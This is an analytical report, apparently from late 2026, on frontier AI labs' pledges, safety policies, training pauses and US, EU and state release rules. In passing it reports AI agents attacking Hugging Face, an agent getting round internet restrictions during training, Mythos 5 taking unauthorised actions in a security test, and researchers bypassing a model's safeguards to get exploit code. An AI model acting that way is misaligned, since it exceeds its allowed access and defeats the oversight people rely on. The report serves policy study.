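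Early release can shrink a developer's lead over its rivals, which gives it an incentive to keep a model private. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research at the company that built it. If the company keeps the model private for six months, it does twelve months' work while its rival does six. If it releases the model at once and the rival gets half the benefit, the rival does nine months' work, so the company's lead grows by three months instead of six.

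Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that using AI to build better AI is the core of its business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. If he is right, Anthropic has the most reason to withhold the model that is most useful for research.

Money limits how far a company can go in this direction. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. It cannot pay that from savings, so it has to sell something or keep persuading investors to wait. The obvious compromise is to sell a good model and keep a better one for research.

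A late release is hard to interpret because a developer that holds a model back for six months may be testing it, using it to get further ahead, or both. The gap between its private and public models depends on how fast research is speeding up inside the company. To estimate that speedup, outsiders would need the forecasts and information about bottlenecks that Anthropic had METR leave out.

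## Whether developers hold back without outside enforcement

AI companies have often promised to be careful even when that means giving something up. They have made pledges to governments, written policies on when they will stop, and in 2026 paused some of their training. They have mostly kept the promises that required little sacrifice better than those that required more, and outsiders have had trouble checking either kind.

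### Pledges to governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more companies joined later. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous faults before release, protect unreleased weights from theft, help people recognise AI-made content and report what their models could and could not do. Apart from the time needed for testing, none of this required a company to delay a release.

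Two years later, Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly shown it was doing. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The 16 companies averaged a little over 50 per cent, and 11 of them scored nothing for protecting model weights.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose how scores zero, and companies have the best excuse for secrecy when the subject is security. The scores also can't show that the pledge changed companies' behavior. OpenAI, for instance, had hired outsiders to test GPT-4 for faults months before it signed.

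In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, agreed to publish a policy on severe risks before a summit in Paris the following February. They also agreed not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. By spring 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a policy, though xAI's was only a draft that covered future models.

OpenAI (2025) reported its own progress before the Paris summit and pointed to its Preparedness Framework, a policy it had published in December 2023. OpenAI had therefore already met this part of the pledge when it signed up in Seoul five months later. Counting published policies also doesn't show whether companies will keep the harder half of the promise, which applies only when a company has a model it can't make safe enough.

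### Policies that depend on competitors

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as one of the elements these policies share. A company names abilities that would be too dangerous without protection, and promises to stop development if a model gains one of them before the protection is in place.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels. A "High" model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

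A later passage, headed "Marginal risk", is a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" such a release, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

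The reasoning is that safeguards achieve less once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere, because a criminal whom ChatGPT refuses will use the other company's model. OpenAI's requirement that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's prevents companies from taking turns weakening their safeguards, but it still lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else.

Each company can also easily pass the test of overall risk when its contribution is judged separately. Suppose a careless release creates a 10 per cent chance of a disaster, and each company that relaxes its safeguards in response adds one percentage point. If four companies did so, each could truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the risk to 14 per cent. OpenAI's leadership decides whether the conditions hold, with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board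 committee, so nobody outside the company has to agree.

Other companies have written similar exceptions into their policies. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and that it would then press the American government to act. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind treated some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them.

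People want a safety policy to hold precisely when a company is in a close race with a careless rival. Companies reasonably argue that one firm's safeguards can't fix that situation, but weakening them could still harm the public, particularly if the rival's model is less capable or harder to get.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. This was the clearest promise of restraint by any leading developer. It had an exception, which Anthropic widened over the next two and a half years and eventually made part of the main commitment.

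| Policy | What Anthropic promised | When the promise would not hold |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause if safety measures fall behind | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Hold back until the required safeguards are ready | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | Delay as needed until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic has no lead left to use up |

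According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic justified the last change by considering what would happen if "one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" while others did not. It worried that the least careful developers would then set the pace. A report summarised by Fudan University likewise argues, at more length, that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer. On that view, a pause should be conditional and should involve several well-resourced laboratories in different countries stopping together, with some way to verify that they have.

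Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, put rough numbers on the argument. In his example, AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if a careful company builds it first, and 60 per cent if anyone else does. A careful company that stops for good would therefore lower the chance from 80 to 60 per cent.

Those numbers are a good argument against quitting, but they give the company little reason not to slow down. If the careful company has an even chance of finishing first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70 per cent. A delay that cuts its chance of winning to 45 per cent lowers the overall chance by one percentage point. The company can offset that loss by using the time to raise the chance of a good outcome if it wins from 80 per cent to a little over 82. The argument also depends on the company being right that it is the careful one, and its rivals probably believe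 the same about themselves.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time he worried about losing the fixed thresholds because danger could then build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive still promises to stop if the company ever comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely. Outsiders would find it much harder to hold Anthropic to a promise that depends on its beliefs than to one that depends on a test result.

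### OpenAI's pauses

The first real test of OpenAI's policy came on 7 August 2026, when the company decided that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Right after the Hugging Face attack, the company had also stopped using its strongest models in research clusters for any work that involved running code or tools with internet access, and then restored this work case by case. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that the company denied reacting specifically to the Hugging Face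 attack.

OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. The most precise figure it published was for monitoring, which used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. That overhead is ongoing, and may matter more in the long run than two lost weeks.

Whether OpenAI kept its written promise depends on how strictly it is read. The policy called for a halt until OpenAI had specified Critical-level safeguards. Some Astra training continued under new rules the company was still writing, while many other workloads stayed paused. OpenAI had also expected to update the policy before any model reached that level, but in mid-August it was still promising to do so. On 1 September it confirmed the rating and set out the safeguards for release. By 11 September, at most five weeks after the first warning,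 Astra was on sale, and Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that demand had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

A broader pause followed when an agent in a training run got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI said its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

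Altman and Brockman later wrote that this 11-day pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reported this claim and added that their essay named no outside verifier. Some competitive loss is plausible, since training clusters are expensive and people were waiting for the results. But the pause was short enough that a competitor might not notice the difference in the next model.

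### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic first responded to the August pause by distinguishing itself from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

Within two weeks, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused, having stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one of them, its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Anthropic said the model kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. If the pause began soon after those incidents, it was still under way, or had only just ended, when Anthropic told Axios that its safeguards made a pause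 unnecessary.

Outsiders learned of both summer pauses only from the companies, after most of the waiting was over. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay, of at least six weeks. Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text) from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted better security for the model's weights and better evidence that the model would behave as intended, and it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

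Of the delays in 2026, this one has the best record of what the developer gave up. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that more than 100 technical staff had moved from improving models to safety and security projects. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, delayed full internal use of one frontier model, and recently paused general release of new ones. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of it.

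Investors do not seem to have objected much to a pause of this length. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares were up about 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement. This is slight evidence, since it covers only one morning's trading and the price had been erratic.

It is harder to know what the delay changed. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and planned to spend the following weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a public deception. Both could be right, because a company can truthfully announce a delay that happens to suit its schedule. The transfer of staff is better evidence of a real sacrifice, since a company on its normal schedule would have wanted those people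 to stay where they were.

### Fourteen days or ninety

In the same November essay, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a strong new model to help build the next. Anthropic then adopted a voluntary 14-day wait as an experiment, which it might later lengthen. During the wait, safety research can continue, but Anthropic won't use the new model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

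Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposed that once models are building their own successors, AI might need six more generations to reach a very dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

Even those totals are too high, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. If the new model makes research *r* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *d* days sets the company back by *d*(1 − 1/*r*) days. If the new model doubles the speed, researchers get as much done in 14 days with the old model as in 7 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait sets the company back by 7 days.

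| How much each new model speeds up research | Total delay over six generations, 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 19 days | 83 days | 125 days |
| 2 times | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |
| 5 times | 67 days | 288 days | 432 days |

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gives a standard for judging the numbers in the table. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time to make their models safer. In the table, only the longest wait combined with the largest speed-up adds a year. The voluntary version adds three to ten weeks.

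In Amodei's defence, a short wait helps most where the danger is greatest. If models could build their successors within days, even two weeks would keep a new model from immediately starting on the next one and give people time to examine it. The wait also creates a procedure that Anthropic or a legislature could extend. But the gap between 14 days and 60 is a fair measure of how far the restraint Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone falls short of what its chief executive thinks the situation calls for.

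The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed changing the waiting period so that it starts only when the public gets the model, according to AdamYedidia's summary in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026). Patel argues that using a model to build stronger AI is riskier than selling it, so a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to sell a model should not use it to build stronger AI either.

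This would remove much of the advantage a company gains by keeping its best model for its own research, and outsiders could see when the clock started. But a company eager to get on with research would have a new reason to release a dangerous model early, and some models, such as one that is very good at hacking, may be safer with a few supervised researchers than with the public. A limited preview could perhaps start the clock instead, though someone would have to decide how limited it could be.

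### Calls for everyone to slow down

The employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 called for a way to slow the whole industry without asking any company to go first. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and wanted the American government to support an international effort to build those tools. Amodei, his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, all signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours.

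Some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer pauses. A popular commentator known as Roon called the pauses a possible success for the letter and added, "Next time let's do it proactively". The timing is consistent with this, but a simpler explanation is that both companies had just learned of alarming behaviour by their own models.

In September Amodei went further and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside companies, then coordinating among developers in democratic countries, then seeking a global agreement. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

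The first step was the only one a company could take alone, and it spread fairly quickly. Anthropic committed to it in September and began working with METR. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The terms include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which partly address Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope for jobs at the company. But the evaluators still lack the legal backing that he thought mattered most.

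Amodei sees this kind of imitation as proof of what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that leading the race gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field.

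Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the second effect outweighs the first. In his view, Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to lead on safety, so its rivals copy both the racing and the safety practices, and he considers Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" anyway. He also suspects that some recruits cite a practice as a reason for joining Anthropic because it helps them fit in there, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts talent. The record so far suggests that companies copy practices that require little sacrifice. Inviting evaluators in can embarrass a company, but doesn't put it months behind.

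### Whether rivals may agree to wait

If developers slowed down together, none would have to go first, but doing so might be illegal. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

American courts treat an agreement among competitors to restrict output as illegal almost automatically, and safety is a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The court replied that the law assumes competition is good, and that anyone wanting an exception for an industry should ask Congress.

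European regulators have also punished agreements to limit technical progress. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement among AI developers to hold back would limit a dangerous technology rather than a protective one, but it would still be an agreement among rivals not to outdo each other.

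Each company can still lawfully pause by itself, and competitors can lawfully petition the government together, as they did in July. Courts are also more tolerant of shared technical standards, because they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. A common test for dangerous abilities is therefore much safer legally than a common release date or a cap on training. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise describes pacing as collective action by developers combined with government measures.

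Apart from the legal obstacle, a coordinated voluntary pause would require developers to agree on a method. Altman raised the idea of such a pause with his staff in September, and by October The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* was predicting that OpenAI would find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree. The disagreement that followed was about what to measure.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that in November Pachocki proposed limits for all developers based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Developers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Under the proposal, they would agree not to go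 below a certain loss until their monitoring of AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of 2.7) and about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1) when its models began to solve open mathematical problems.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December that every company measures loss on its own private code, so the scores aren't comparable. He also pointed out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability. The difference came from later training. He argued that companies would put more into reinforcement learning if they capped only pretraining, and that this "may be a more dangerous path".

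His objection also applies to Anthropic's own six-week delay, which covers pretraining. OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning but not pretraining. A company that pauses one stage can move its computers to the other, so a pause would have to cover both for outsiders to rely on it.

### Why the pauses were short

One explanation for the record is that companies hold back when the wait is short, when an incident has just embarrassed them, and when they can wait without losing their lead.

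| Case in 2026 | Length | What prompted it | Did rivals do the same? | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Anthropic paused at around the same time | No, announced afterwards |
| Anthropic stops training unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in July | OpenAI paused at around the same time | No, announced afterwards |
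| OpenAI stops training and testing its top models | 11 days | An agent got onto the internet | No known match | Publicly known while it lasted, but no named verifier |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | No known match | Perhaps, through evaluators inside the company |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for research | 14 days per model | No incident | No known match | Perhaps, through evaluators inside the company |

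Companies have held back only briefly in every case, though they have withheld releases for longer than they have stopped training. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale while its Glasswing partners used it. A company that withholds a product loses revenue but can still use the model itself, while stopping training delays everything that comes after it.

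Incidents explain the first three cases but not the last two. Anthropic's winter delay is the best counterexample because the company volunteered it. The company was still under some pressure, since the delay came four months after the July incidents and less than a month after METR reported how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Mowshowitz cautions, about the whole record, that circumstances outsiders can't see sometimes force Anthropic's decisions.

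The claim about the lead is the hardest to test, since nobody knows how far ahead a company would have been without its pause. OpenAI lost about 25 days of some kinds of training between August and October, and Anthropic lost several weeks in the summer and at least six more weeks in the winter. When two rivals stop for similar periods, neither falls far behind the other. Dearnaley suggested that OpenAI's troubles that autumn had made it easier for Anthropic to slow down. If so, Anthropic's apparently voluntary restraint depended partly on its rival's bad luck.

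The broken or weakened promises fit the explanation too. Anthropic's original promise to pause had no time limit, applied before any incident, and could have made the company fall behind its competitors. Anthropic withdrew it before any model had required a pause.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, included a similar choice in its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. A leading American company finds evidence that its newest model is working against it, while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In one ending, the company applies quick fixes and continues, and humanity loses control. In the other, it slows down, and the American government protects the company's lead by giving it the computing power of its domestic competitors. The scenario is fiction and isn't evidence of how real companies would behave, but the group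 evidently found it hard to imagine a leader slowing down for long unless someone else protected its lead.

January will be a better test. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by then. If rivals release stronger models in the meantime and Anthropic still waits, it will be the first leading developer to accept a long, expensive pause without a recent incident to explain it.

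## How governments now shape when and to whom models are released

In 2026 the American government stopped leaving release decisions entirely to developers. That June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two leading models by sending the company a private letter, and two weeks later it approved the first customers for an OpenAI model. Both interventions came within a month of an order in which President Trump disclaimed any power to license AI models. California, New York and the European Union have also passed laws, but these mostly require developers to publish or report what they know.

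### The executive order of 2 June

The order followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, Trump called off a signing in May hours beforehand, over concerns that the draft could slow American companies competing with China. The draft would have invited developers to submit models up to 90 days before public release. The White House cut the period to 30 days after industry representatives complained that it would delay products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

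The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. Other dangers, such as helping an amateur make a biological virus or flattering users into delusions, do not make a model qualify.

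Taking part is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model qualifies while still building it. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get early access partly to protect critical infrastructure, so the order makes the idea behind Project Glasswing national policy.

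The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If officials used all 30 days and the partners then had the model to themselves for another 30, everyone else would wait 60. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, describe the period as a review before public release and warn businesses that it could delay the tools they rely on. The order's wording allows a longer delay than their description implies.

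Nothing in the section on reviewing models authorises a compulsory licence or permit. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a company that thought officials had treated it unfairly could not sue under it. According to another article in Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have created a licence without an existing law that allowed it or a new one from Congress.

The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short. The order also set up a clearinghouse to check reported software flaws and coordinate fixes, work that overwhelmed volunteer maintainers during Glasswing. The report noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse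 in the next year's budget.

### Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department, a private notice that one company needs an export licence for a particular product. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as requests came in, so it cut off access for everyone.

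The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in its own tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

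On the day of the letter, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company doubted that anyone could make a model completely resistant to such bypasses. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough for a recall, developers would have to stop releasing leading models altogether.

Anthropic had good reason to play down the finding, but its claims about other models are specific enough for a rival or a government laboratory to check. The government's case is harder to assess because it did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive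 raised concerns with the White House beforehand. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day, 19 days after the letter. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

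In return for the US lifting restrictions on its advanced AI models, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the withdrawal did little to hinder attackers, who could have done the same things with models still on sale. It also deprived the Glasswing partners of a defensive tool. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to the partners that lacked it, including those abroad.

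### OpenAI's approved customers

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 Sol openly on 26 June, but at the government's request it announced a limited preview that day instead. The Next Web (2026) reported that officials had individually approved about 20 partners, and that this was the first time an American company had launched a leading model under a government-managed list. OpenAI described the government's role more mildly, saying the preview was for a small group whose participation it had "shared with the government".

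Officials made this request five weeks before the deadline for the classified test and the voluntary framework. The order had not yet produced a threshold for deciding whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous enough to need a preview.

The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI began it the next day, according to Quartz (2026). The preview had lasted 13 days. As far as is known, the agencies published no findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the preview revealed any problems or led to better safeguards.

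A review of the finished product could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because that came from OpenAI's own tests.

OpenAI complied but did not want the arrangement to become normal. It said it believed in broad access, and Altman wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI stood to lose sales, but its objection has some merit regardless. Companies and software maintainers not on the list had to defend themselves with older tools for two weeks, and nobody has explained publicly what they got in return. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the government's limits could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models.

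It is debatable whether OpenAI could have refused. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier served as a threat to every other developer. Kessler's testimony supports this. When a congressman asked how the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's route.

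### The framework that the public cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework on 1 August and went through it with selected companies three days later, but did not publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." Several agencies share the work of reviewing models. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are almost ready for release.

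During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it, and limit its own employees' access. The limit on employees' access is the framework's most interesting provision, because many earlier proposals overlooked internal deployment, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. A strict version would stop a company from using its best model for research for up to 30 days, more than twice as long as the wait Anthropic later adopted voluntarily. But staff may already have been using a model for months by the time it is almost ready for release.

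The framework leaves out open-weight models, which is strange because review before release matters most when a model can't be recalled. Officials may have thought that the leading open-weight developers, which are Chinese, would never submit their models for review. But American companies publish weights too, and Nolan found that some were unsure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to.

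### What the law requires at release

Companies can decline a voluntary framework, at least formally, but California's frontier AI law, which came into force in January 2026, is mandatory. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and describe the role outside evaluators played. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The law also requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models.

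California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most reportable incidents involve death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation but cannot stop a release. In 2024 the legislature passed a stronger bill that would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it.

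New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Lawmakers removed an earlier draft's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

The EU's AI Act goes further, presuming that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model, open-weight or not, must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The developer must also publish a summary of the training data, but most of the safety evidence goes to the Commission, not the public.

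Developers don't need the European Commission's permission to launch a model. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its procedure is public, unlike the one the US Commerce Department used in June.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories promise to send the Commission a safety report on each new model around the time of its release. They also promise not to proceed if the risks are unacceptable, though each company writes its own criteria for which risks are. They have to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to deal with the risk.

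| Rule | What developers must publish | Can officials delay a release or recall a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | Safety framework, and a risk summary with each new model | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same | No |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training data | They can order a restriction, withdrawal or recall, but launches need no approval |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of safety documents, where needed | No, but signatories promise to hold back a model with unacceptable risks |
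| US executive order | Nothing | No, on paper |
| US export controls | Nothing | Yes, as Anthropic found |

Since 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The rules mostly govern what chatbots say and do little to slow the development of stronger models.

### Which rivals would have to wait too

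A binding rule could solve the problem that made voluntary pauses short, because a company loses less by waiting if its rivals have to wait too. But each of the American interventions in June applied to only one company. Anthropic lost its best product for 19 days while OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then lost 13 days of general sales. A developer that expects to be singled out has a reason not to disclose a worrying test result.

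The law that Amodei outlined in November would bind every leading American laboratory. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside laboratories. The government could block risky training, and companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. The law would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of being the only careful company in America. It would also avoid the antitrust problem, since rivals would be obeying a law rather than making a private agreement.

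Foreign rivals would not have to wait. If each new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait sets a laboratory back by about 45 days, because researchers can keep working at half speed with the old model. Raschka estimates that the best closed model leads the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, by 93 days. Two 90-day waits or three 60-day waits would use up almost all of that lead. This probably overstates the loss, since Chinese developers learn from American releases and would slow down somewhat too. Even so, a long series of waits seems to require either a larger lead or an agreement with China.

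The international effort that the "Pacing the Frontier" letter called for in July is the only proposal here that could let a country hold back models without losing ground to foreign rivals. It can't do that yet because the tools it needs don't exist. A government would want to know within weeks if another country had secretly resumed a large training run. An agreement would also have to cover open-weight models, or a developer could publish one that gave every outsider the abilities the participants were holding back.

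In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stronger measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. In November, Casar prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

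The bill would stop law-abiding American companies from racing, but not foreign developers, who could take the lead if the pause lasted more than a few months. Supporters could reply that an American halt might make a treaty easier to negotiate, since Chinese leaders would have less reason to fear losing. That is possible, but the bill would give up America's lead before any country had agreed to a treaty.

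| Proposal | Competitive cost it removes | Rivals abroad | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
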